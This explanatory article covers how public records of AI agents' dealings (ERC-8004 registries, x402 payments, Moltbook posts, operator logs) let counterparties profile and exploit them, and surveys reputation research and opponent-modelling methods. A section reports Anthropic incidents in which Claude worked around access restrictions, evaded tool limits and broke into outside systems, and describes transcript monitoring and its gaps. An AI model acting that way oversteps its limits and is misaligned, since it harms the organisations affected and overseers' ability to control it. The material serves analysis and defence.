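# How Shared Records of Behavior Let Adversaries Profile and Exploit AI Agents

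## What is a shared interaction history, and how can it be used against an agent?

A shared interaction history is a stored account of an AI agent's past dealings that parties other than the agent and its owner can read. These records include customer ratings, payments on a public ledger, forum posts and server logs. They help strangers decide whom to deal with and give investigators evidence when a deal goes wrong. But they also show how an agent tends to behave, so anyone about to bargain with it or trade against it can study them first.

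### Agents, principals and policies

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that can answer questions and also take actions such as sending messages, calling other programs and spending money. *SoK* (Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues, 2025) sorts cryptocurrency agents by how much they decide for themselves. The simplest look up a wallet balance when a user asks. Others carry out explicit orders, such as swapping one currency for another. The most independent receive only a goal, such as keeping a portfolio balanced, and plan their own trades over days or weeks.

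The person or organization an agent acts for is its principal, and the other side in a deal is its counterparty. Each agent in a multi-agent system may hold private information, according to the definition in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka et al., 2025). In bargaining, the most valuable private information is usually the reservation price, the worst price a party would still accept.

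An agent's policy is the rule, possibly random, that maps what it observes to what it does. Outsiders rarely see it. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) formally models an agent on a blockchain as an identifier, some cryptographic keys, a list of capabilities, a level of autonomy and a pointer to an AI model that may be opaque. Such an agent interacts with the blockchain only by submitting transactions, so an observer must infer its policy from those transactions. The resulting estimate is called an opponent model.

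### Four kinds of record

A blockchain is a ledger copied across many computers, which agree on new entries by a fixed procedure. Cryptographic links between successive blocks of entries protect the old ones from alteration. Agents already use blockchains to pay each other. The payment protocol x402, from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, lets a program pay for a web service as part of requesting it. It has by far the most traffic of the agent payment protocols, according to *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026), though monthly volume has fallen since a peak in late 2025. Each payment settles as a transfer of USDC, a digital token worth a dollar, and adds the two addresses, the amount and the time to a record that anyone can read and nobody can erase. The time recorded is that of the block containing the payment. Block counts in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues,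 2026) work out to about 12 seconds per block on Ethereum, 2 seconds on Base and under half a second on BNB Smart Chain.

Reputation registries store opinions about agents. The main public example is ERC-8004, an Ethereum standard described below. On January 30, 2026, the day after the standard went live, a client gave agent number 14645 a score of 80 and wrote that the agent's makers would change the industry with their way of standardizing agent interactions. Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026) shows the review. Anyone can read reviews, and any wallet can post one except those of the agent's owner and operators. A client can revoke a review, but this only flags the entry, and the original stays visible. The ledger dates each review by its block, and this client also attached a file with a timestamp in milliseconds.

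Public forums and marketplaces where agents interact leave records that are less structured and contain much more text. Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, is the best documented. Gautam, Olstad and colleagues (2026), in *The Moltbook Observatory Archive*, wrote a program that checks the site for new posts every two minutes. In 78 days it collected 2.6 million posts and 1.2 million comments from about 176,000 agents, and the team published the full dataset for anyone to reuse. Account holders can delete a post from the site, but not from copies that outsiders have already made. Moltbook's timestamps are also finer than those on any of the three blockchains. *Autoreflection* (2026), a study of another copy of the forum, used timestamps precise to a fraction of a second to estimate how fast individual agents write.

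According to *Lessons from Moltbook* (Tran, 2026), an account on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, may belong to a real agent, a hijacked one, a script or a person. The security firm Wiz found that about 1.5 million agent accounts traced back to only 17,000 people, an average of about 88 accounts each. An observer who treats each account as a separate agent with its own habits will sometimes model the same operator many times.

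Operator logs are the records that companies keep while running their systems. Several parties often hold pieces of the same log, even though it looks private. In an x402 payment, for example, the paying agent sends the address of what it wants to buy, a description and a reason before any money moves. According to *Hardening x402* (2026), all three travel unencrypted in the payment message, first to the seller's server and then to the facilitator, a central service that settles the payment. At least two outside companies can therefore read and keep what the agent wrote, with timestamps as precise as their clocks allow. Each can delete its copy, but the principal can't check that it did. Logs can also leak. Wiz got into Moltbook's database through an exposed backend, since patched, and found private messages and almost 35,000 owners' email addresses.

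### How ERC-8004 works

ERC-8004 was designed as a shared record. Contributors from the wallet maker MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase proposed it in August 2025, and it has run on Ethereum's main network since January 29, 2026. *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026) reports that by September it was live on more than twenty networks, though still formally a draft. It consists of three registries, each a program on the blockchain that anyone can query.

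The Identity Registry gives every agent a number and a token that its owner holds. The token points to a registration file, which lists the agent's name, what it does, and the addresses where other programs can reach it. The registry also links the agent to the wallet that receives its payments. The owner can sell the token, and the agent's identity and accumulated reputation go with it.

The Reputation Registry collects feedback. Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026) documents the following fields for each entry. The right-hand column, added here, describes how useful each field is to someone building a profile.

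| Field | Content | Use to an observer |
|---|---|---|
| agentId | Number of the agent under review | Gathers all reviews of one agent |
| clientAddress | Wallet that sent the review | Ties the agent to its customers |
| feedbackIndex | Running count of this client's reviews of this agent | Indicates how often the two deal |
| value, valueDecimals | A whole number, possibly negative, and how many of its digits are decimals | A score, a response time, a sum of money |
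| tag1, tag2 | Free labels such as "accuracy" or "speed" | The kind of work or quality in question |
| endpoint | Address of the service under review | Which of the agent's services the client used |
| feedbackURI, feedbackHash | Link to a longer file, and a fingerprint of that file | Possibly the task, the tools and a payment receipt |

A value of 7950 with two decimals means 79.5. The standard doesn't define the number's scale or meaning, so clients have chosen their own. For example, Xiong and colleagues found 732 entries on Base labeled "revenues", with a median value of about 1,660. Nobody checks these figures, but if they are true, a competitor can see an agent's revenue on a public ledger.

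The longer file can reveal more than the entry. It may name the exact task and include the transaction number of an x402 payment. That number makes the review more believable, but it also links the review to a payment record that was previously separate.

An agent has little control over its shared interaction history. An older draft of the Ethereum standard required an agent to sign an authorization before a client could leave feedback, but the deployed version dropped this requirement.

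The Validation Registry lets an agent ask a named, independent validator to check a piece of work and score it from 0 to 100. In the older draft, the request points to a file with everything the validator needs, including inputs and outputs. If that file were public, it would be the richest of the three sources for a profiler. This is not a risk yet, because the designers have withdrawn the registry for rework and the official deployment leaves it out.

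Outsiders can currently learn less from the two live registries than their size suggests. Xiong and colleagues counted about 173,000 registered agents and 155,000 reviews on three blockchains by mid-May 2026, but only 3% of the agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that declared a working service. Most agent activity happens off the blockchain, but *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a statistical analysis on the Ethereum research forum, found that this outside activity leaves measurable traces in the registries.

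### The attack in four steps

Suppose, as a much simplified example, that a bakery chain has an agent that buys its flour on a marketplace that publishes every negotiation, including the offers. A flour mill is about to sell to the agent for the first time.

1. **Collect.** The mill downloads the agent's last twenty negotiations. Sixteen ended in a purchase and four in no deal.
2. **Model.** In all twenty, the agent opened low and then raised its offer in steps of 5% of the opening figure. Most purchases closed at the second step. In the four failures it made five steps, reached 125% of its opening offer, and walked away. The mill concludes that the agent always opens at 80% of its reservation price.
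3. **Predict.** The agent now opens at $400 a tonne. By the mill's model it will go up to $500 and no further.
4. **Exploit.** A seller who had not read the record would probably have settled at $440. The mill turns down every offer until the agent reaches $500, and then accepts. On 200 tonnes the bakery pays $12,000 more than it would have.

The record contained strategic leakage, which is information that lets others gain at the expense of the agent or its principal. The mill obtained it without lying or accessing the bakery's computers, and the agent followed its instructions exactly. The model could be wrong, since four failures are weak evidence and the bakery may have changed its agent's instructions last week. But the mill would lose at most one sale by guessing wrong, and it might not lose even that if it can come back with a lower price.

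*Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* (2026), by Ethereum privacy researchers, gives the closest published description of such an attack on ERC-8004. In its scenario, a trading service relies on several specialized agents. Its routing agent consults a risk agent fifty times a day, and the ratings go on the ledger. A competitor that indexes those ratings learns which agents the service uses, how often and with what results, and can reconstruct its trading strategy in real time. This attack is also hypothetical, and the paper uses it to motivate a privacy layer that the researchers designed. The registry does publish the fields the attack relies on, but the scenario assumes that clients post ratings far more diligently than most do now.

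### Reading, writing and seeing what is pending

The mill only read the shared history, and the records it read were accurate. People often group two other abuses with this one, but they require different defenses.

One way to misuse a shared history is to write false entries. A dishonest mill could invent satisfied customers for itself, or dissatisfied ones for a rival, using Sybil identities, which are many false identities controlled by one party. Reviews on ERC-8004 cost pennies to fake, and many are fake. False entries harm whoever believes them, whereas reading harms the agent that an entry accurately describes. Measures against forgery can make reading easier. ERC-8004's main protection against fake reviews is to let readers count only reviewers they recognize, which, according to the ACTA paper, requires honest reviewers to be identifiable too.

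An adversary can also exploit an action that is still pending. A blockchain transaction usually waits in a public pool before a block includes it, and others who see it there can get their own transactions in first, which is called front-running. The profit available to whoever can choose, insert or order the transactions in a block is called maximal extractable value, or MEV. According to *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026), MEV is concentrated along the path a transaction takes to the chain. An attacker on that path doesn't have to predict the agent's next move from its habits, because the move is already visible. Sending an order by a private route hides it while it is pending, but once it goes through, it joins the public record, and a profiler can use it to guess the next order.

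Profiling also works very differently from prompt injection, the best-known attack on AI agents. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a post, web page or message, and the agent mistakes them for orders. Gautam and colleagues flagged 9,247 Moltbook posts, 0.35% of the total, that matched known injection patterns. Injection works only if the agent reads the attacker's text, and it makes the agent do something its principal never wanted. A profiler instead reads the agent's history and exploits what the agent would have done anyway, so filtering incoming text doesn't help. Testing the agent by itself doesn't help either, since the flour buyer would pass by never exceeding its limit. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues point out more generally that agents that are safe individually can still form an unsafe system.

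### What an attacker needs

A record is useful for this purpose when its entries are linkable, timely and detailed.

Linkability is the ability to tell that two entries belong to the same agent. The mill would have learned about the flour market but nothing about the bakery from twenty negotiations by twenty unknown buyers. ERC-8004 links entries by design, through the agent's number, its payment wallet and any other identifiers in its registration file. Removing the name may not prevent linking. *HFIPay* (2026), a proposal for private cryptocurrency payments, gives each payment a fresh address but warns that the amount, asset type, timing and source of funds can still work as statistical fingerprints. Gautam and colleagues addressed a similar risk on Moltbook by withholding the list of which agents follow which, because clusters in it might reveal who operates them. Their archive does, however,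 include a field for the owner's handle on the social network X.

How recent an entry must be depends on the business. A month-old record of a negotiation over flour may still be useful, while a trading agent's rival may need entries within seconds. Age also matters because, as Singh notes about reputation scores, a model update can change an agent's behavior overnight, so last month's feedback may no longer describe it accurately.

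Shared records differ most in how much detail they contain. The compliment to agent 14645, with its score of 80, is useless to an adversary because it reveals nothing about how the agent decides. An x402 message that states what an agent is buying and why is more useful. In the flour example, the mill relied almost entirely on the four failed negotiations. If the marketplace had published only the sixteen closing prices, the mill would have learned what the bakery usually pays, but not the most its agent will pay.

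## What do shared records of behavior make possible?

A mill that ships damp flour to a buyer it will never deal with again loses nothing unless other buyers find out. This is the main reason for a marketplace to publish past dealings, even if the same records help a mill work out the most the bakery's agent will pay. When something goes wrong, records also let people reconstruct what an agent did. Keeping trade honest and investigating failures require different kinds of records, and neither obviously requires publishing every offer an agent makes.

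### Indirect reciprocity

Traders who meet often can keep each other honest, since each can stop cooperating when the other does. Strangers need to rely on indirect reciprocity, in which people help those known to have helped others, so a third party returns the favor. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, worked out when this can survive among selfish players. They were studying the evolution of human cooperation, not AI agents.

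In their model, chance pairs up two players and makes one the donor and the other the recipient. The donor can pay a cost *c* to give the recipient a benefit *b*, which is larger than *c*. The two never meet again, so the recipient can't return the favor. In the simplest version every player has either a good or a bad reputation, which depends only on what the player did the last time it was a donor. Defectors never help. Discriminators help everyone except recipients they know to be bad. They know any given recipient's reputation with probability *q*, and they give the rest the benefit of the doubt. Discriminators can hold out against defectors only if

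*q* > *c*/*b*.

To see why, suppose a player surrounded by discriminators is deciding whether to help. Refusing saves *c* but gives the player a bad reputation until its next turn as a donor. Both roles are equally likely in every round, so in a long game the player can expect to be a recipient about once before that turn. The donor it meets will know of the refusal with probability *q* and, if it knows, will withhold *b*. Refusing therefore loses the player *qb* on average, so the player does better by helping if *qb* is more than *c*.

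With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, the threshold is one third, so cooperation can survive even when agents know nothing about most of the partners they meet.

The game must also last long enough for reputations to matter, averaging more than (*bq* + *c*)/(*bq* − *c*) rounds. At the same cost and benefit, that is 2 rounds if discriminators know every reputation, 5 if they know half, and 11 if they know 40%. Even in a very long game, discriminators must also start out as more than *c*/(*bq*) of the population, which is two thirds when they know half of the reputations.

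Public records help most in large groups. In one set of simulations by Nowak and Sigmund, about ten random onlookers saw each act, and helpers gave up only a tenth of what recipients gained. The share of the group that saw each act therefore fell from about half in groups of 20 to about a tenth in groups of 100. Cooperative strategies averaged 90% of the population in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100. A ledger that anyone can read removes this limit, because an agent can look up a stranger's record just as easily in a large group as in a small one.

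The result depends on strong assumptions. The cost and benefit of helping are the same for everybody, and no two players meet twice. Whatever a discriminator knows about a reputation is true, whereas a review on a real registry may be fake. Higher-earning strategies spread from one generation to the next, which only loosely resembles companies switching to whichever agent performs best. Players can use someone's history only to decide whether to help, not to bargain harder as the mill did, so the model includes the benefit of a record but leaves out the harm.

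Even within the model, cooperation comes and goes. Once defectors die out, players who help everyone do as well as discriminators and can slowly replace them by chance, after which defectors return. A discriminator that refuses to help a defector also gets a bad reputation itself, because the score records the refusal but not the reason for it.

The economist Robert Sugden had already proposed a way around this, a rule under which an agent keeps its own standing when it refuses someone in bad standing. Nowak and Sigmund thought his rule was closer to how people behave. But observers who apply it need a more detailed record that shows whom an agent refused and what that partner had done before. They can also mistake a justified refusal for an unjustified one, and that error can cause others in later judgments.

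### Tests on AI agents

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) tested whether language models cooperate in this way. The researchers told six models from 2024 and 2025 to maximize their own points in four games where selfish play leaves everyone worse off than cooperation would. The games were the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game and the traveler's dilemma, in which two players gain by slightly undercutting each other's price. The researchers then added one of several mechanisms to each game. Under two of these mechanisms, repeated play and reputation, each round had an 80% chance of leading to another.

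The table gives average payoffs across the four games, on a scale where 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | How it works | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | One round, no history | 0.07 |
| Reputation, richer history | New partner each round; players also see how the partner's earlier partners had behaved | 0.23 |
| Reputation | New partner each round; players see the partner's last three rounds | 0.32 |
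| Repeated play | Same partner each round; players see the last three rounds | 0.59 |
| Mediation | Players can hand their decision to a neutral program whose plan they know | 0.70 |
| Contracts | Players can agree to pay each other depending on what they do | 0.80 |

Reputation helped, but much less than repeated play did. Theory gave no reason to expect so large a gap, since Tewolde and colleagues proved that each of these mechanisms can in principle support full cooperation among rational players. Payoffs fell slightly with the richer history, from 0.32 to 0.23, even though it contains the information needed to apply Sugden's rule. The error margins overlap, so the safest reading is that the extra information did not help. In a follow-up on the prisoner's dilemma, the reputation mechanisms also tended to work better when players saw fewer past rounds.

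The models' choices suggest why. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round, as discriminators would. But they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. Because they punished bad records without rewarding good ones, a model had no reason to make sacrifices to build a good record.

In repeated play, two agents already have the history they need from dealing with each other, and outsiders never have to see it. Contracts and mediators did even better than repeated play and needed no history. The case for a public record of an agent's behavior is therefore weaker where the agent can find steady partners or sign enforceable agreements.

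Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, got much better results from a different kind of record. Their main test was a version of Nowak and Sigmund's game in which no pair meets twice. After each round, the recipient posts a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. Later donors can read all the messages before deciding whether to help.

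The experiment tested eight models, five times each. The four classed as reasoning models never helped anyone without the messages, but helped in 69% to 100% of rounds with them. For the four chat models, the rate rose from between 0% and 36% to between 60% and 99%. Every model helped more often with the messages, though some of these averages are shaky because results for the weaker cooperators varied a lot between runs.

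The gain depended on whether the game had a known last round. When it did, the reasoning models mostly refused to help, even with gossip. Refusing is rational because nobody gains from a good reputation in the last round, and the same logic then applies to each earlier round. Zhu and colleagues derived a condition for cooperation in the open-ended game. Every agent hears every report, so information is no longer scarce, but agents must be patient enough to value a payoff one round from now at *c*/*b* or more of the same payoff today. An agent that its owner plans to retire next week, or can relaunch under a new name, may not meet that condition.

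Zhu and colleagues also replaced the messages with a single digit, 1 or 0. Cooperation dropped sharply when agents had no agreed meaning for the digits, and several models still did worse than with messages even after being told that 1 was good. This seems to be the opposite of the CoopEval result, where more information brought no benefit. The difference may be because the messages contain a witness's verdict on the donor, while CoopEval's longer histories were lists of moves that each model had to interpret for itself. This is only a guess, since the studies also differ in their games, models and prompts. If it is right, a short judgment of conduct may support cooperation best, and such a judgment is less useful to a profiler than a full list of moves.

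Both studies gave the agents a ready-made format for reputation. In *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked whether agents could invent one. Their agents were small neural networks that learn by trial and error, not language models. Ten agents played a donation game in random pairs and shared their opinions of each other with their neighbors in a network. Nobody told them what counted as good behavior, and they learned how to rate others and how to act on the ratings only from their own payoffs.

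Agents that rated one another and shared their opinions ended up cooperating, while agents trained by a standard method without reputation settled on defection. Removing the shared opinions cut cooperation markedly. Removing the part that updates ratings from direct experience prevented cooperation altogether, because the agents then had only hearsay that wasn't based on anyone's experience. In a more complex game, where agents collected coins on a grid, the improvement was moderate.

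Song and colleagues also placed one learning agent among nine others with fixed rules. Two of the nine cooperated with everyone, whatever their reputation. The learner cooperated steadily with the seven that responded to reputation, and slightly less with the two that didn't. The information that helped it find reliable partners also helped it identify those two as easy targets. It learned that it could exploit them, but that cheating them every time would damage its reputation with the rest.

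### What buyers pay for a good record

The best evidence of what a reputation is worth in money comes from a human market, since simulated points are a poor guide. In *The value of reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) ran what they describe as the first randomized field experiment on an online reputation system. Earlier studies had compared sellers with different ratings, but they couldn't fully separate the effect of reputation from other differences, since highly rated sellers may also write better descriptions or answer questions faster.

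One of the team, John Swanson, was an established dealer in vintage postcards with a net score above 2,000. He prepared matched pairs of lots and offered one lot from each pair, chosen at random, under his own name and the other under one of seven new identities that started with no feedback. He gave buyers the same service under every identity, and the two lots in a pair went on sale in different weeks so that buyers wouldn't notice the match.

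Across 198 pairs, buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more to the established name, which also sold 63% of its lots, against 56% for the newcomers. A 2003 working paper by Resnick and colleagues put the premium at 7.6%, and both figures are in use. The 8.1% result is less certain than its fame suggests, because it only narrowly passed a one-sided significance test, its 95% confidence interval just includes zero, and the data come from one dealer selling one kind of inexpensive collectible.

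In a second experiment with 35 pairs, one or two negative reviews did not detectably change what buyers would pay a new seller. This surprised Resnick and colleagues, because negative feedback was rare and should have been informative. A sample that small could have missed a modest penalty. Still, the buyers seem to have rewarded a long good record and overlooked a short bad one, the opposite of what CoopEval's language models did.

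The premium came from a record that contained very little information. Buyers on eBay could rate a seller +1, 0 or −1 and add one line of comment, and the auction page displayed the total. The record didn't show the lowest price Swanson would accept for a box of valentines. Ratings of buyers mattered little, because a seller could wait for the money before shipping.

The same reasoning applies to the flour market. If the bakery's agent pays in advance, the mill takes almost no risk and has little need for the agent's history. The bakery does need the mill's history, because it has to trust that good flour will arrive. A marketplace that publishes delivery ratings for sellers would keep most of the benefit measured in the eBay experiment without exposing a buyer's sequence of offers. Published trades and prices have other uses, such as helping traders judge what goods are worth, but those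 are a separate issue.

### Reconstructing what an agent did

A score is enough to choose a supplier, but investigating an incident takes much more information. In October, for example, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, reported several kinds of unintended action. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and had submitted a sensitive form on a real website. It had also worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and had used link-shortening services to get past limits on its own tool for fetching web pages.

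Some of the websites belonged to U.S. federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House, and judged the real-world impact minimal. No rating system could have supported those steps, because a reviewer has to see which requests an agent sent, and in what order, to tell whether it dodged a fee or found the same data free elsewhere.

Such cases are harder to find than to store. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four occasions when Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

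Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, the stored records of what a model read, wrote and did in each run. The scan missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access. Staff found that set in August while assembling files for the independent evaluator METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, about 2% of the total, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

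Evidence of a January break-in sat in the company's files for about seven months before anyone recognized it. The company found it because staff were preparing files for an outside evaluator, which is a good argument for letting outsiders read logs. Using Claude to review Claude's transcripts made a search of this size practical, but the reviewer could have the same blind spots as the model it was reviewing.

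Transcripts also allow experiments. Anthropic staff edited one to make it clearer that the situation was real, then ran Claude Mythos 5 on the altered version. They found that the model still took offensive actions, even though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. Confusion about the simulation therefore didn't fully explain the behavior, which investigators couldn't have learned from the original log alone. Anyone else with a transcript and access to the same model could run similar tests. A rival, for example, could test which change in an offer would make an agent concede.

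These logs are not public, though Anthropic released one transcript so that others could build on the analysis. Its October review left out the organizations' names and many details, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Anthropic's investigators needed complete records and METR needed access to some of them, but neither needed the records to be public. However, outsiders must trust Anthropic to keep its logs intact and hand over the right ones. Copies held by an independent party would reduce that dependence, as long as someone also controls who can read them.

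Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act similarly requires high-risk AI systems to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify when a system may pose a risk and monitor how it works in use. Under Articles 19 and 26, both the provider that puts a system on the market and the organization that uses it must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Regulators can demand a provider's logs if they give reasons, but none of these articles requires anyone to publish the logs.

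The duties do not apply yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, which took effect in July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, *The National Law Review* reported. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already need safety checks under other EU laws, such as medical devices. Buying flour for a bakery is in neither group, so these articles wouldn't oblige the agent's owner to keep a log.

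## How is an agent's next move predicted from its past ones?

The flour mill built its opponent model with simple arithmetic and assumed that the bakery's agent would keep to its pattern. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) surveys more general methods, which all predate today's language-model agents. It defines a model of another agent as a function that takes part of the interaction history and returns a prediction about that agent, such as its next action, a label for its style of play or an estimate of its goals.

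### Counting past actions

The simplest method counts how often an agent took each action and uses each action's share of the total as its probability. If a bakery's agent bought flour in sixteen of twenty negotiations, the method gives an 80% chance that it will buy next time. Game theorists have used this method since 1951 in a model called fictitious play. The method ignores circumstances, so later versions keep a separate count for each situation. For example, they count how often an agent accepts an offer just after the seller has cut the price.

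*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) gives such counts for AI models that played the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. The table shows how often a model from each developer cooperated after each outcome of the previous round.

| Previous round | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 99.6% | 98.7% | 99.2% |
| Model cooperated, opponent defected | 47.3% | 62.6% | 9.1% |
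| Model defected, opponent cooperated | 32.3% | 64.7% | 15.9% |
| Both defected | 16.3% | 39.7% | 15.1% |

All three models cooperated about 99% of the time while things went well, so a record of smooth dealings would hardly help an observer tell them apart. Their behavior differed after a defection. An opponent that betrayed Anthropic's model could expect it to cooperate in the next round 63% of the time, compared with 9% for Gemini. Similarly, the four failed negotiations revealed the most in the bakery's record. These figures describe models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may play differently.

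The hard part is deciding which situations to count separately. Each round of this game has four possible outcomes, so an observer needs four counts to look back one round and 4⁵, or 1,024, to look back five. The observer needs enough categories to keep different behaviors apart, but not so many that most stay empty. Albrecht and Stone describe programs that choose the categories automatically. One counts over histories of several lengths and uses the shortest that predicts about as well as the longest.

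Case-based reasoning is another way to handle empty categories. The observer stores each past situation with the action the agent took, then predicts a new action from the most similar stored cases. However, someone has to define "similar". Depending on the definition, the closest match to a $500 offer during a flour shortage might be a $500 offer in a normal year or a $600 offer in another shortage.

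### Choosing among known types

Counting from scratch can take many observations. Type-based reasoning often needs fewer, because the observer starts with a list of complete policies, called types, and only has to work out which one the agent is following. An expert can write the types, or the observer can reuse models of agents it has met before. The observer gives each type a starting probability. After each action, it uses Bayes' rule to update them, multiplying each type's probability by the chance that this type would have acted that way, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1.

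Suppose a buyer knows of two types of selling agent. Type A accepts a low offer 70% of the time and type B 30% of the time, and the buyer thinks both are equally likely. It then reads that a particular seller accepted five of the last six low offers. The two types would produce that sequence with these probabilities:

- Type A: 0.7⁵ × 0.3 ≈ 0.0504
- Type B: 0.3⁵ × 0.7 ≈ 0.0017

The first number is about 30 times the second, so the odds are about 30 to 1 that the seller is type A, a probability of about 97%. A quicker way to get the odds is to multiply by 7/3 for each acceptance and divide by 7/3 for each refusal. Five acceptances and one refusal give (7/3)⁴, or about 29.6.

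Six entries were enough to identify the type, but the next move is much less certain. Even a type A seller refuses three in ten low offers, so the chance that this seller accepts the next one is only about 69%. The estimate of the seller's type also depends on the starting probabilities. If only one seller in ten were type A, the same six entries would make type A only 77% likely.

The method can also give a high probability to a wrong type. Suppose the seller is neither type and accepts half of all low offers. It might easily accept 53 of 100, and the same calculation would then give type A a probability above 99%. Albrecht and Stone list this as a basic limitation, since the probabilities only compare the types with each other and can't show that all of them are wrong.

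An observer can learn to predict an agent faster by testing it, for example by making a very low offer to see how a selling agent responds. Such a test can spoil the deal. A shared record reduces the need to take that risk, because other counterparties may already have made low offers and published the responses.

### Imitating the policy

With a long enough log, an observer can fit a model that reproduces the agent's choices, without relying on a list of agent types. The observer trains the model on past situations, each paired with the action the agent took, then uses it to predict what the agent would do in situations the observer expects.

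The stand-in may be a decision tree, a neural network or a finite automaton, which is a small machine with a few internal states and a fixed action for each. An agent that copies its opponent's last move, for instance, needs only two states. One algorithm in Albrecht and Stone's survey looks for the smallest automaton that fits every action so far, and revises it whenever a new action contradicts it. Small automata are easy to use, but finding the smallest one that fits can be very slow. The task is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

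In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to language models. They used AlphaEvolve, an AI tool that searches for useful programs, to find readable models of how people and language models play repeated rock-paper-scissors. An observer can use a readable model to understand a player's habits as well as predict its moves. Their analysis also suggests that the strongest language models can play with more strategic depth than people do, so even a sophisticated agent can be modeled this way.

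Sometimes an observer only needs to label an agent's strategy, because it can then use a reply it has prepared for that label. Researchers have trained classifiers to recognize strategies in new games of the video game StarCraft, using recordings of expert players that were each labeled with one of six strategies. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) takes the same approach to language models in repeated games, where the labels are rules for responding to past moves.

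### Estimating preferences from offers

Assuming that an agent will repeat its past behavior may lead to poor predictions when the terms of a deal change. Knowing the agent's preferences is more useful then, because the observer can work out which of the new options it would prefer. Methods for estimating preferences assume that the agent pursues some goal fairly consistently and search for the goal that best explains its offers.

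In *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) tested such a method in a simulated dispute over a sports facility. Six parties, all run by OpenAI's GPT-4.1, had 24 rounds to settle five issues. Each party had private scores for every option and a private minimum total score. Of the 720 possible deals, only three satisfied all six parties.

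The method keeps a list of hypotheses about each party. Each one specifies how much the party cares about each issue and which options it likes. Offers and statements both update the list by Bayes' rule:

- **Offers.** The method assumes that negotiators demand a lot at first and gradually concede. A hypothesis becomes more likely if, under it, the offer would be worth about as much to the party as a negotiator should be demanding at that stage.
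- **Statements.** A language model reads each message and extracts a stance, such as a preference for one issue. If one hypothesis gives that issue half of the total weight and another gives it a fifth, the statement favors the first by 2.5 to 1.

Konishi and colleagues ran 500 negotiations with each method. With ordinary prompting and no explicit estimates, all six parties agreed 37% of the time. The rate rose to 56% when every party estimated the others' preferences from offers alone, and to 62% when they also used statements. When each party simply asked a language model to guess the others' scores, the rate was 32%.

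The advantage of reading statements was modest, and it almost disappeared when only the lead party made estimates. The rate of full agreement was then 46%, against 45% with offers alone. Deals that satisfied at least five parties, including the two with vetoes, were slightly more common with offers alone. The lead party's average squared error was 159 with both kinds of evidence, 189 with offers alone and 163 with the language model's guesses. The guesses were nearly as accurate on average as estimates from both kinds of evidence, but led to far fewer agreements. Konishi and colleagues suggest that their method did better because its errors were spread more evenly across the parties.

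The method treats statements as broadly truthful, which is risky in a negotiation. It also doesn't estimate anyone's reservation price. In this experiment the estimates helped the parties find a deal, but a hostile counterparty could use the same estimates to see which concessions the other side most wants.

### Simulating the opponent with a language model

The most flexible method is to give a language model the transcripts and ask it to play the opponent. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a negotiating agent that does this before every move. In the main game, a seller with a private cost of 43 and a buyer with a private budget of 63 bargain over a price for up to ten turns, and then the same two agents play again. In a second game, agents trade two resources that they value differently.

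Before each move, the agent drafts five candidate messages, each based on a different strategy. A second language model reads the history of past negotiations, summarizes how the opponent tends to behave, and answers as the opponent would. The agent plays each candidate out to the end of the negotiation against this simulated opponent and sends the message that earned the most. When the opponent's response is uncertain, the simulator's instructions are to assume the best outcome for the agent, which makes the agent more likely to try things it hasn't tried before.

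Plain language models made little use of experience. When two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash negotiated twenty times and could see the full history, their results mostly stayed flat. Simulation improved the average result for each of three other models, Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3, in both roles of both games, and it beat the alternatives in 11 of those 12 comparisons. The alternatives included letting the model think for longer, having a model score the candidates without simulation, and simulating the whole negotiation within a single answer. Liu and colleagues don't give units for the gains in their tables, and some of the margins were very small, so the rankings are more informative than the sizes of the gains.

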